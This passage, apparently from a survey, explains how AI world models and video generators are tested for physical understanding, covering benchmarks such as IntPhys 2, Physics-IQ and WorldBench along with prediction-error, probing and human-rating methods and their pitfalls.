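Studies of models trained on Othello provide some indirect evidence. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues examined two models trained to predict moves, one on championship games and the other on artificially generated ones. Both did well on the usual tests, but when the researchers forced unexpected moves, the championship model failed immediately while the other still produced nearly perfect games. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained models to reconstruct the board. Many reconstructions were wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board, which suggests the models had kept about as much information as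 their original task required.

These models predicted legal moves rather than winning ones, so the results don't show that high-scoring agents memorise their play. The argument is also weaker against games with new levels, where replaying recorded moves fails. WorldTest, a protocol for testing agents, goes further by letting them explore without rewards and then testing them in a changed environment.

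A robot has to correctly predict the results even of actions it decides not to take. To avoid spilling a full cup, it has to predict that tipping the cup will cause a spill, but recordings of competent people contain few spills. Fung and colleagues describe AI glasses that coach the wearer through cooking or assembling furniture. An assistant like this has to plan far ahead and adjust when the wearer makes a mistake.

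Rare events barely affect an average. If a model is wrong only about an event that happens once in 1,000 steps, its accuracy is 99.9%. But a robot that takes 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of meeting the event at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Beckmann and colleagues found such a case in the taxi model. Situations in which a journey had already lasted at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from the destination made up 0.1% of the usual situations. In a test with longer journeys they made up 5.4%, and the model's position signal weakened sharply in them. A separate test can deliberately include many such cases. This argument depends only on the difference between typical conditions and the ones a robot will meet, so it holds however the model works inside.

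### Seeing the present and predicting the future

Gao and colleagues split world modelling into perception and prediction so that they could test a model's reading of a scene separately from its knowledge of physics. Their benchmark, WM-ABench, has more than 100,000 questions from six simulators and covers 23 narrow skills.

In the perception tasks, models count objects, compare speeds, trace an object's path through a series of frames, or work out how a scene looks from above using front and side views. In the prediction tasks, they choose the picture that shows what happens next, for example after two objects collide or a robot arm pushes something. Harder versions involve several actions in a row or two balls hitting a third at once. The wrong options also come from the simulator and show the result of a different action from the same starting point, or of the same action from a different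 starting point, so a model can't reject them just because they look odd.

Among the models tested on the full benchmark, Qwen2-VL had the highest averages, 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction. Almost all the models scored close to chance at tracing paths. In a smaller test with real-world images, eight models scored between 23% and 40% on this task, where guessing would give 25%, although all eight were nearly perfect at recognising colours and shapes. The best model scored 43.8% at predicting the result of several movements in a row through a house, compared with 90% for people.

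The models also confused properties that have nothing to do with each other, and tended to rate blue objects as faster than green ones. To measure this kind of confusion, Gao and colleagues changed one property at a time and calculated how far the model's accuracy moved:

s-RE = (1/N) Σ |p̄ − pᵢ| / p̄

Here pᵢ is the model's accuracy on version i of the property, such as one colour, and p̄ is the average accuracy across all N versions. If a model were right 66% of the time with green objects and 54% with blue ones, the average would be 60% and the result 10%. A model that ignored colour when it was irrelevant would score zero. In counting tasks, the effect of colour ranged from 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 17% for Qwen2.5-VL.

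Most of these models date from 2024. Gao and colleagues also tried newer ones, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions per task. Accuracy at predicting where a car would end up rose from 60% for GPT-4o to 81–85% for the newer models, compared with 98% for people. Scores for colliding and sliding objects rose from 47–60% to 60–79%. But no model exceeded 70% at working out the view from above, and accuracy at judging which movement lasted longer barely improved.

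Newer models have since replaced these as well, so the near-random scores should not be taken to describe AI in late 2026. Some recent evidence still points to a problem. *The Flip Test* (November 2026) concludes that video world models fail to learn the state of the world. In Humanity's First Exam, the leading models' mistakes still came mainly from errors in visual perception.

### The case against separate tests

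The gains between GPT-4o and o3 suggest that general models may acquire physical knowledge as they improve, without special tests to guide them. Garrido and colleagues (2025) similarly argued that intuitive physics emerges when models train on natural video. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested this on IntPhys 2, where models have to tell possible events from impossible ones. A model trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%, one trained on 128 hours scored 54%, and one trained on 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by young children scored 50%. Guessing gives 50%, and people scored 96%.

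More video evidently did not help on this test, but the largest of these models had only 654 million parameters, so the result may not apply to the biggest general models. Finding out whether physical knowledge has emerged still requires a physical test. The objection would succeed if general scores closely predicted physical scores, even among models of similar size, because a separate test would then add almost nothing. Wide differences on physical tasks between models with nearly equal general scores would favour separate tests.

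Another objection is that only success at the final task matters. The taxi model trained on shortest paths had a poor map, but on ordinary journeys it found the best route 97% of the time. Access to a world model also does not guarantee better decisions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) compares agents' results on the same tasks with and without a world model, and concludes that the agents fail to use it to look ahead.

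This objection is reasonable when a model will be used under the same conditions in which it was tested. When conditions change, the taxi results are evidence against it. Without detours, the shortest-path and random-walk models both produced valid routes 99% of the time. With a 10% chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-path model's rate fell to 8%, while the random-walk model's was 100%. Testing the final task would be enough if such differences were rare in robots and other practical systems. If they were common, separate tests would help detect the weakness before anyone relied on the system.

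Finally, a model may fail a physical test because it misreads the picture. Gao and colleagues tested for this by keeping only the items on which the models correctly identified an object's colour and shape and whether it was moving, which removed about 30% of the items. For the four models they compared, accuracy on the rest changed by between −1.1 and +4.0 percentage points, so they concluded that the models lacked physical knowledge as well. That conclusion goes a little too far, because predicting a collision depends on speed, direction and distance, which the filter did not check.

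*PhysMind* (2026) reports a more even mix of causes of error in a system that answers questions by rebuilding a filmed scene as a physics simulation and running it. Of 117 errors, 32% began with misjudged objects or positions, 13% with barely visible objects, and 28% with fitting the simulated motion to the film. Perception was therefore a major cause but not the only one, at least for this kind of system. A more direct experiment would give a model a correct and complete description of the scene before asking for a prediction. This would help separate perception errors, which would disappear, from errors in physical reasoning, which would remain.

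## Can a model tell possible events from impossible ones?

Tests of whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones are based on infant experiments that use a method called *violation of expectation*. An infant sees two matched events, one possible and one impossible. For example, a toy rolls behind a screen, and when the screen lifts, the toy is either still there or gone. If infants tend to look longer at the empty space, psychologists take this as evidence that the infants expected to see the toy. Researchers test AI models in much the same way, measuring prediction error instead of looking time.

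### From looking time to prediction error

A model that predicts video makes larger errors on some videos than on others. Researchers call the size of the error *surprise*, though the word implies nothing about what the model experiences. In *IntPhys 2*, the calculation has four steps:

1. Software cuts the video into overlapping windows, typically 16 to 32 frames long.
2. The model receives one part of each window and predicts the rest.
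3. The software measures how far the prediction is from the real frames.
4. It combines the errors from all the windows into one number and compares this with the number for a matched video.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, write the error in a general form. Without the optional term for actions, it is:

S(x) = d( p(f_C(x)), f_T(x) )

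Here f_C turns the visible part of the video x into a list of numbers, f_T does the same for the hidden part, and p predicts the second list from the first. The distance d is often the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual lists. In V-JEPA, Meta's joint-embedding predictor for video, these lists are compressed descriptions of the frames, while other models predict the pixels.

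In the *pairwise test*, the software compares two videos that are identical except for the impossible event. The model gets the pair right if

S(impossible) − S(possible) > 0

Random guessing scores 50%. In the *single-video test*, the model has to classify each video on its own, calling it impossible if the model's prediction error exceeds a fixed threshold. This is harder because some scenes are difficult to predict even when nothing impossible happens. Suppose a model's errors are 0.30 and 0.33 for the possible and impossible versions of a scene with a plain floor, and 0.50 and 0.53 for a scene with moving leaves. The model gets both pairs right because its error is higher for the impossible version each time, but no single threshold classifies all four videos correctly. With a threshold of 0.40, for example, it would classify both plain-floor videos as possible and both videos with leaves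 as impossible.

Researchers usually test language models that accept video by asking them whether the events in a video are plausible and scoring the answer. This test uses a single video at a time, as does the test given to people.

The window length limits what the pairwise test can measure. At 30 frames per second, 16 frames cover about half a second, which may be too short for an object to disappear behind an obstacle and reappear. At two frames per second, 16 frames cover eight seconds, but the motion becomes jerky. Researchers have to compromise on a frame rate, and a model's score depends partly on which one they choose.

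### Four videos for every scene

*IntPhys 2* guards against shortcuts, such as an object that appears more often in the impossible videos, by using four videos per scene. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in it:

| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| **Brick in the path** | Possible | Impossible |
| **No brick** | Impossible | Possible |

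Each row and each column contains one possible and one impossible video, so a model that rates every video with a brick as impossible gets two of the four right, as does one that rates every change of course as impossible. The pairwise test also keeps such shortcuts at 50%. A model that predicts changes of course poorly will get the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong. To do better, a model has to combine information about the obstacle and the motion.

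This design cancels single cues but not every combination of cues. For example, a camera might look into a box, turn away and look back. The four videos could show an object both times, an empty box both times, an object that vanishes and an object that appears from nowhere. A program could find the two impossible videos by checking whether the first and last frames match, which takes some memory but no ability to predict motion.

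The benchmark covers four principles. *Permanence* means objects continue to exist when they are out of sight, and *immutability* means they keep their shape and structure. *Continuity* means objects move along unbroken paths, and *solidity* means they can't pass through each other. In every scene, something is hidden from view, either because an object blocks it or because the camera moves.

The 1,416 videos fall into three sets. The debug set has 60 videos of five simple scenes, each rendered three times so researchers can check whether details such as drifting clouds change a model's answer. The main set has 1,012 videos of 253 scenes at three levels of difficulty. The held-out set has 344 videos of 86 difficult scenes, all with moving cameras. Its correct answers are private, so researchers can get a score only by submitting their model's answers to the public leaderboard run by Meta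 FAIR, Meta's AI research group.

### Results on the old and new versions

*IntPhys 2* reports these scores for 2025 models, with the human scores based on majority votes:

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos 4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAE v2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
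| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original benchmark but close to chance on its successor, so the ability measured by the first test did not carry over to more complex scenes. The new scenes are more realistic and keep objects hidden for longer, so weak short-term memory may explain part of the drop. Camera movement probably does not explain it, because the predictive models also scored near chance on scenes with a fixed camera.

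V-JEPA 2's held-out score is also weak evidence that it does better than guessing. It got 97 of 172 pairs right, or 56.4%, with a standard error of about 3.8 points, so the score is less than two standard errors above 50%. The main-set scores are slightly inflated because most models were run about a dozen times with different settings and each score is the best result. Each held-out score comes from a single run.

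A much higher score followed in 2026, from a system with no training on video. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, used four image encoders trained on still pictures. Each frame's list of numbers is a point z in a space with many dimensions, so the whole video becomes a path through that space. From one frame to the next, the path moves by

vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ

and the angle between vₜ and vₜ₊₁ measures how sharply it turns. Internò and colleagues calculated how much the speed and the turning angle varied, along with measures such as acceleration. In each pair, the program labelled the video with the less regular path as impossible. The four encoders together were right on 93.3% of IntPhys 2 pairs.

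Internò and colleagues describe the link between irregular paths and impossible events as purely statistical, and do not argue that the encoders represent physics or reason about it. A high pairwise score on IntPhys 2 therefore does not establish that a model understands the four principles. Low scores are still informative, because a model at chance is failing to use even this statistical difference. The program's score also does not show that it has nearly reached human level, because it compared two videos, given that one was impossible, while people judged each video alone.

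### Minimal video pairs

A *minimal video pair* consists of two nearly identical videos with the same question but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos, which is stricter than scoring each answer separately. Meta FAIR uses this design in MVPBench, which covers intuitive physics and the understanding of space and time.

A model that guesses independently on two questions, each with two possible answers, has a 25% chance of getting both right. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50% on the separate questions and 0% on the pairs. Requiring both answers to be right therefore penalises models that respond to what the two videos share, such as the setting or the wording of the question. In the pairwise test of surprise, by contrast, guessing scores 50% because the model makes only one choice per pair.

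*The Flip Test* applies the same idea to generated video. A model generates one video from each of two starting frames that should lead to opposite outcomes, such as a block just inside its tipping point and a block just outside it. On simulated scenes, no model got more than 5.3% of the pairs right, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

A model can score below chance if it favours one outcome regardless of which frame it receives. If it produces that outcome with probability p, it gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is one half and less otherwise. For example, a model that let the block fall 94% of the time, wherever the block was, would score about 5.6%. The low scores are therefore consistent with models whose output depends little on which frame they receive, though videos in which neither outcome clearly happens would also lower the scores. Every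 model scored 7 to 26 points higher on real scenes, but the simulated pairs are the stricter test because only they keep everything constant except the variable that decides the outcome.

### What raises a model's prediction error

The pairwise test assumes that any extra error in the impossible video comes from the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked this with a method called *localized violation of expectation*. They marked when the possible and impossible videos first differed and in which patches of the picture, then compared the error in those patches with the usual average over the whole picture. They cite a precedent from infant research, a 2016 experiment by Yeung and colleagues in which the places infants looked at revealed a reaction that their total looking time did not.

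One of the models was an early version of a V-JEPA that Xu and Cai trained on recordings from cameras worn by young children. They tested it on 150 pairs from a dataset called Physical Concepts:

| | Right at the event | Wrong at the event |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the whole picture** | 47 | 19 |
| **Wrong on the whole picture** | 24 | 60 |

The usual method marked 66 pairs as correct, but in 19 of them this was because of errors elsewhere in the picture. At the event itself, the model's error was higher for the possible video. In another 24 pairs, the error at the event was higher for the impossible video, but averaging over the whole picture hid this.

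This model got 44% of the pairs right by the usual method, no better than guessing, so these proportions may not apply to stronger models. But the two methods also gave different results for models with better scores. On continuity, the score of a model trained on another set of children's recordings fell from about 80% to 54% when Xu and Cai counted only the error at the event. The score of a larger V-JEPA trained on about two million videos rose from 68% to 73%.

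Local error also has problems. If an object vanishes, the patches where it should have been show only background, which may be easier to predict than a moving object. Xu and Cai suggest that such motion could explain why the error was sometimes higher for the possible event, but they have not tested this.

Hristov and colleagues ran an experiment that separates motion from physical possibility. They simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. As with the ball and the brick, each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. They rendered 256 arrangements of these four cases and gave V-JEPA 2 the first 12 of 48 frames.

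On average, V-JEPA 2's error was higher when the sphere stopped, both in mid-air over the opening, which is impossible, and on the platform, which is possible. The impossible event therefore had the higher error only over the opening. The error depended on how the sphere moved, not on whether the motion was possible.

The single-video test went no better. Hristov and colleagues chose an error threshold using 24 separate arrangements and applied it to the rest. It classified 80.7% of the videos correctly over the opening but 27.1% over the platform, for an average of 53.9%. It also flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible, including every one in which a sphere came to rest on the platform.

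Other factors also affected the error. In about 84% of the windows from videos of colliding and sliding objects, the original clip had no higher error than frozen versions made by repeating a single frame, even though nothing happens in a frozen clip. The scoring method may be partly responsible, because it let the encoder process the whole window before the model made its prediction. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error.

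The predictions contain some information about cause and effect. When Hristov and colleagues gave the wrong action to three other models that predict an action's result, the models' errors rose. But prediction error measures how hard a video is to predict, and a video can be hard to predict for reasons other than impossibility.

### Likelihood tests for video generators

Most current video generators use *diffusion*, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a video remains. Many of them work from a text description and do not predict hidden frames from visible ones, so the method described above does not suit them. *LIKEPHYS* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tests them by estimating to which of two videos a generator assigns the higher probability.

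They add the same noise to a possible video and an impossible one, then have the generator predict the noise. The loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

L(x) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, xₜ is the video with noise at level t, and ε_θ is the generator's prediction of the noise. Training reduces this loss on real videos, so a lower loss suggests that the generator assigns a video a higher likelihood. The link is approximate, because the loss gives only a bound on the likelihood. The final score is the percentage of pairs in which the possible video's loss is at least as high as the impossible video's. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

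Yuan and colleagues tested 12 video generators on 12 kinds of scene, including bouncing balls, pendulums, flowing water and shadows. The best generator, Hunyuan T2V, had an error rate of 43.6% and the worst had 60.8%. The ranking agreed moderately with people's ratings of the physics in the generators' own videos, with a rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best of three automated judges.

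Some generators had error rates far above 50%, meaning they consistently rated the impossible videos as more likely. For cloth waving in the wind, eight of the 12 generators had error rates above 75%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible events may sometimes be visually simpler. In some of the impossible videos, for example, parts of the cloth freeze, and still cloth is probably easier to reconstruct than rippling cloth. The four-video design of IntPhys 2 would help cancel out a preference for stillness, but the pairs in LikePhys do not.

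The same test gave weak results on the original IntPhys. Eight of nine generators had error rates between 43.6% and 51.1%, and Hunyuan T2V had 30.5%. V-JEPA, measured by prediction error, had an error rate of 1.7% (98.3% accuracy).

### Reading physics from internal activity

A generator may contain information about physics that its loss does not reveal. To look for it, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and learns to label videos as possible or impossible. The model does not change during this training. A *linear* probe computes a weighted sum of the activity values, so it can find information only if the model stores it in a simple form.

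A diffusion model normally starts from noise, so it has no internal activity for an existing video. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) solved this in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* by running the generation process backwards, from the video to noise, and recording the activity along the way. They trained linear probes on 60% of the videos and tested them on the rest. On IntPhys and a similar benchmark called InfLevel, the probes averaged 81.3% for the generator WAN-1.3B and 71.4% for V-JEPA 2. Two other generators also beat V-JEPA 2. A probe on the compressed video that enters the generator scored 50%, so the information appears only during the generator's processing.

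This is the main evidence that video generators encode physics better than V-JEPA, but it depends on Esmati and colleagues' decision to average scores over all the layers, the successive stages of processing in a network. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that probes on V-JEPA 2 are near chance for roughly the first third of the layers and then jump to between 85% and 95% on IntPhys. If a third of the layers scored 50% and the rest 90%, the average would be 77%. WAN's best layer reached 88.9%, within V-JEPA 2's range. The two studies trained their probes differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that comparing best layers would shrink or erase the generators' lead. On IntPhys 2 there was no overall lead, and every model scored between about 55% and 68%.

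The ranking also depends on the type of probe. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared linear probes with a more powerful type that can relate different moments in a video to each other. They scored IntPhys 2 by scene, giving credit only if the probe rated both possible videos above both impossible ones. There are six ways to choose the top two of four videos, so guessing gives about 17%. They also turned the physics questions from MVPBench into minimal pairs without text, where guessing gives 25%. These are the results for the best layer of each model:

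| Model | IntPhys 2, linear probe | IntPhys 2, powerful probe | Minimal pairs, linear probe | Minimal pairs, powerful probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video (a generator) | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

The generator is slightly ahead with linear probes, which Esmati and colleagues used, but comes last with the powerful probe. V-JEPA and VideoMAE seem to store more of their information in the relations between moments, which a linear probe can't use. Differences of a few points on the IntPhys 2 test mean little because it had only 51 scenes.

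A powerful probe could also learn to solve the test itself instead of measuring what the model has learned. To check, Punzo and colleagues retrained the probe with random labels, and its IntPhys 2 scores fell to between 8% and 20%, around the level of guessing. When they shuffled the frames of each video, most scores dropped sharply, but the powerful probe's score for V-JEPA 2.1 stayed the same, so that result apparently does not depend on the order of events.

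Another check is to run the same probe on something simpler than the model and measure the model's gain over that control. This comparison is useful because a network's activity can't contain more information about a video than the video itself. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) makes a similar point about sentences. Hristov and colleagues ran this comparison on single IntPhys 2 videos. A linear probe scored 57.9% on V-JEPA 2's activity and 50.0% on basic statistics about colours and changes between frames, a real but modest gain of about eight points.

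### Why probes and behavioural tests can disagree

A behavioural test scores what a model does without extra training, such as how well it predicts a video or which video it treats as more likely. For video generators, behavioural tests give very different results from tests that read the model's internal layers. WAN, CogVideoX and LTX were all close to chance on IntPhys when Yuan and colleagues compared their losses. Esmati and colleagues could read plausibility from the layers of generators in the same three families, and the best layers scored above 76% at nearly every noise level.

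A probe can detect an impossible event that an average error misses, partly because it learns from labelled examples which parts of the model's activity matter. Suppose a model describes a scene with 1,000 numbers, and only five of them depend on whether a ball has passed through a brick. A probe can give those five numbers large weights and ignore the rest. An average error gives each number the same weight, so small differences in lighting or texture can outweigh the impossible event. However, because the probe learns from labelled examples, it may pick up some other regularity that separates the possible videos from the impossible ones.

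A model can also contain information that it does not use. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* reports that probes work best in the middle layers of V-JEPA 2 and less well towards the output. To look for signs that a video generator uses the information in a layer, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while the generator made a video. In WAN, noise in the early layers made the video least plausible, although the probes had worked best on later layers.

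This experiment shows that the early layers matter, but not that the generator uses the information the probes found. Noise disrupts everything a layer does, and Esmati and colleagues judged the damaged videos with their own probes. The edits to the taxi model described earlier gave stronger evidence, because they changed only the represented position and the model's next turn changed to match. A similar experiment on a video model would change only whether the network represents a brick in the ball's path, and check whether the ball in the predicted video bounces or rolls on.

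Until such experiments exist, the choice between the two kinds of test depends on how people will use the model. Some systems already use prediction error to pick the most plausible of several generated videos, so their users need a test that measures that error. A probe result matters more to developers who plan to train the model further, since it suggests that the model already contains information about physics that training can build on.

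## How is a generated video scored for its physics?

A model that can tell possible videos from impossible ones may still generate impossible ones, so researchers also score the videos that models produce. The most direct method is to film a real experiment, give the model the beginning, and compare its continuation with the rest of the recording. The benchmark Physics-IQ, built by Motamed, Culp and colleagues, uses this method. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) later audited its prompts, recordings and arithmetic. Other methods, which need no matching recording, measure a physical constant in the generated video or ask people or other AI models to look for mistakes.

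### Predicting a filmed experiment

Physics-IQ has 66 experiments on solid objects, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. In one, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. Motamed and colleagues ran each experiment twice and filmed both runs from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. Models have to predict the last five seconds of each video. All models receive a written description of the scene, along with either the first three seconds of video or only the frame at the three-second mark.

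Software compares each prediction with the first take of the experiment. For three of the four metrics, it converts both videos to greyscale and marks every pixel that changes noticeably from one frame to the next. It then measures the overlap between the marked areas as *intersection over union* (IoU), the area marked in both videos divided by the area marked in either.

| Metric | What it compares | Calculation |
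|---|---|---|
| Spatial IoU | Where things move | Overlap of all pixels that change at any time |
| Spatiotemporal IoU | Where and when | The same overlap for each frame, then averaged |
| Weighted spatial IoU | Where and how much | Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ) |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | How the pictures look | Average squared difference between pixels |

In the weighted metric, aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of frames in which pixel i changes in the two videos. Suppose the real ball and the generated ball each cross 100 small patches of the picture, and 60 of those patches are the same. Together they cross 140 different patches, so the spatial IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. If the generated ball took the same path as the real one but started a second late, the spatial IoU would be 1 and the spatiotemporal IoU would be much lower.

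These metrics give higher scores to videos that match one particular outcome. A generated splash could be physically correct and still score lower because it went left when the filmed one went right. The metrics also do not measure whether energy or momentum stays constant.

### A ceiling set by the second take

Real experiments do not repeat exactly either, so even an excellent prediction will differ from the recording. Physics-IQ allows for this by comparing the second take with the first in the same four ways. The result, called the *physical variation*, is treated as the best score a prediction could be expected to reach. The name is confusing for the three overlap metrics, because a higher value means that the two takes are more similar. The averages are 0.66 for "where", 0.53 for "where and when", and 0.57 for "where and how much".

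Let v be a metric's value for the generated video and r its value for the second take. The original score is

score = clip[ ⅓ × (Σv/Σr for spatial + Σv/Σr for spatiotemporal + Σv/Σr for weighted) − average(v_MSE − r_MSE) ]

Each Σ sums over all 198 videos, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The best system at the time of the audit had average overlaps of 0.439, 0.339 and 0.339. Dividing these by the averages for the second takes gives 0.66, 0.64 and 0.60, which average 0.63. The system's pixel error was 0.005, compared with 0.002 for the second takes, so the last term subtracted only 0.3 points out of 100. The published score was 62.6.

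Rädsch and colleagues object to dividing one sum by another, because it gives some experiments more weight than others. Take a single overlap metric and two experiments, one that repeats well and one that doesn't:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Sum divided by sum | Average of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical variation | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6/1.0 = 0.60 | (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 |
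| Model B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8/1.0 = 0.80 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50 |

Model B scores higher under the original rule, although it failed the second experiment completely. Model A scores higher when each experiment has its own ceiling and counts equally. Under the original rule, a model's score can also exceed the ceiling in one experiment, and the surplus can offset failures in others.

The new formula scores each video n separately and then averages over all 198:

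sₙ = ¼ × [ min(1, r_MSE/v_MSE) + min(1, v/r) for spatial + min(1, v/r) for spatiotemporal + min(1, v/r) for weighted ]

The drawback is that ratios with a small denominator are unstable. An extra overlap of 0.1 raises a model's ratio by 0.5 in experiment 2, but by only 0.125 in experiment 1. The ceiling also comes from just one repeat, so an unusually different second take would set it too low and make the experiment too easy. A benchmark could reasonably give repeatable experiments more weight, since more of their outcome is predictable.

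The new formula also gives pixel error far more weight. Under the old rule, pixel error lowered the leading system's score by 0.3 points, and it now makes up a quarter of the total. But when Rädsch and colleagues changed only the formula, the ranking of the six models they tested stayed the same, so the change in ranking came from the prompts and recordings.

### Unclear prompts and moving grabbers

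Of the 198 prompts, 69 were unclear. Some were wrong about what happens in the video, others described an action that was already over by the three-second mark, and many left out something essential. For example, the tennis ball prompt did not indicate the ball's speed, so it did not rule out a generated video in which the ball stopped before reaching the duck. Rädsch and colleagues wanted each prompt and starting frame to give a person enough information to predict the outcome without revealing it.

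Their new prompt for this experiment doesn't fully meet that standard. It mentions that the ball hits the duck, so the model no longer has to predict the collision, only how it looks and what follows. They also rewrote every prompt in the style that each model's developer recommends. The original prompts already asked for a still camera, but the new ones describe the fixed shot in more detail and ask for a realistic scientific demonstration with only the described objects and actions. The new scores therefore reflect what an experienced user would get.

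In 59 of the 198 recorded videos, something unrelated to the experiment triggered the motion metrics. For example, the mechanical grabbers that released falling objects kept moving afterwards, and a model lost points if it did not reproduce their movement. Rädsch and colleagues froze the parts of the picture where this happened, and the whole picture once the physical event was over.

They then generated four full sets of videos with each of six models, which received only the starting frame and the text:

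| Model | Original score | Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 (1st) | 32.2 (3rd) |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 (2nd) | 34.8 (1st) |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 (3rd) | 33.4 (2nd) |
| P-Video | 22.5 (4th) | 25.3 (6th) |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 (5th) | 29.1 (4th) |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 (6th) | 26.5 (5th) |

*Kendall's tau* measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Of the 15 pairs formed by the six models, 11 kept their order and four reversed it, so tau is (11 − 4)/15, or just under 0.47 (the paper gives 0.46). Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the low tau, because resampled rankings under the same version of the test correlated above 0.9 with each other. But a tau from six models is weak evidence of how a longer ranking would change.

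Wan 2.2 lost its lead for two reasons. Cleaning the recordings lowered its original score from 35.4 to 31.1, which suggests that some of its advantage had come from movement unrelated to the physics. It was also the only model that did worse with the new prompts.

Sora 2 gained the most from them. On the original recordings and formula, its score rose from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. When a camera moves, nearly every pixel changes, so the overlap with a film from a fixed camera falls sharply even if the objects behave correctly. The score of 12.7 therefore partly measured camera control. Six months earlier, in October 2025, Sora 2 had scored 42.8 with the same prompts, though only in a single run. By December its score had fallen to 13.5. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but did not identify its cause. Companies can change a model that runs on their own servers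 without changing its name, so a score for such a model should be reported with the date of the test.

### Measuring gravity in a generated video

A Physics-IQ score combines many kinds of physics, so a developer cannot tell from a low score what to fix. *WorldBench* tests one concept at a time. One part has 469 videos on motion, hidden objects, support and perspective, and measures how much the outlines of real and generated objects overlap. In a study with 50 people, this overlap correlated at 0.85 with their ratings of motion quality and at 0.77 with their ratings of realism. That is good evidence that comparing areas of the picture captures much of what viewers notice.

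The other part measures physical constants. For gravity, the researchers filmed falling objects in front of a checkerboard, at a known distance from the camera, so that software could convert pixels into metres. The software follows the object through the generated video and fits the curve

x(t) = x₀ + v₀t + ½at²

where x₀ is the starting position, v₀ the starting speed and a the acceleration, which should be 9.81 m/s². For friction, a steel block slides down a ramp at angle θ, and the coefficient is

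μ = (g sin θ − a) / (g cos θ)

If a block accelerates down a 30-degree ramp at 2 m/s², the coefficient of friction is about 0.34. Viscosity is calculated from the steady speed of a steel ball sinking through glycerine, corn syrup or honey. The method measured gravitational acceleration as 9.78 m/s² in real recordings of objects in free fall, so large errors in generated videos come from the models.

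These are the results for free fall from four versions of Nvidia's Cosmos, which received a short clip and continued it. The second number in each cell is the standard deviation, the typical distance of one video's result from the average:

| Model | Starting from real clips (m/s²) | Starting from simulated clips (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1 (autoregressive) | 4.2 ± 3.7 | 10.8 ± 2.9 |
| Cosmos-2, 2 billion parameters | 8.9 ± 4.8 | 4.3 ± 5.1 |
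| Cosmos-2, 14 billion parameters | 8.4 ± 3.5 | 4.2 ± 6.7 |
| Cosmos-2.5 | 4.8 ± 4.5 | 10.5 ± 3.9 |

The average of 8.9 seems close to the truth, but with a standard deviation of 4.8, many individual objects fell far too slowly or too fast. For gravity, the two models that came closest on real clips were the furthest off on simulated ones, contrary to WorldBench's conclusion that models perform similarly on real and simulated scenes.

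Models that received only a single frame did worse. On simulated scenes, Kling 3.0 averaged 5.8 m/s², Runway Gen-4.5 averaged 1.2, and CogVideoX averaged slightly below zero, meaning its objects accelerated upwards on average. A single frame doesn't show how fast an object is moving or whether the video should run in slow motion. A video at half speed would give a quarter of the true acceleration, so some of the low values may reflect a wrong choice of playback speed rather than a wrong path.

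Most of the models barely distinguished the three liquids. They did better on friction, usually giving rubber a higher coefficient than plastic. Measurements like these are easy to interpret, but each needs its own controlled experiment, so the method covers few kinds of physics.

### Human ratings

People can judge almost any scene without a special experiment. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,486 real clips, some filmed from a third-person view and some from cameras worn by people in kitchens. Five generators received the first frame and a caption of each clip. Ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees looked for physical mistakes in the generated videos. Two worked on each video independently, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. For each mistake, such as a block of ice that grows as it melts, the annotators recorded the time,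 the type and an explanation.

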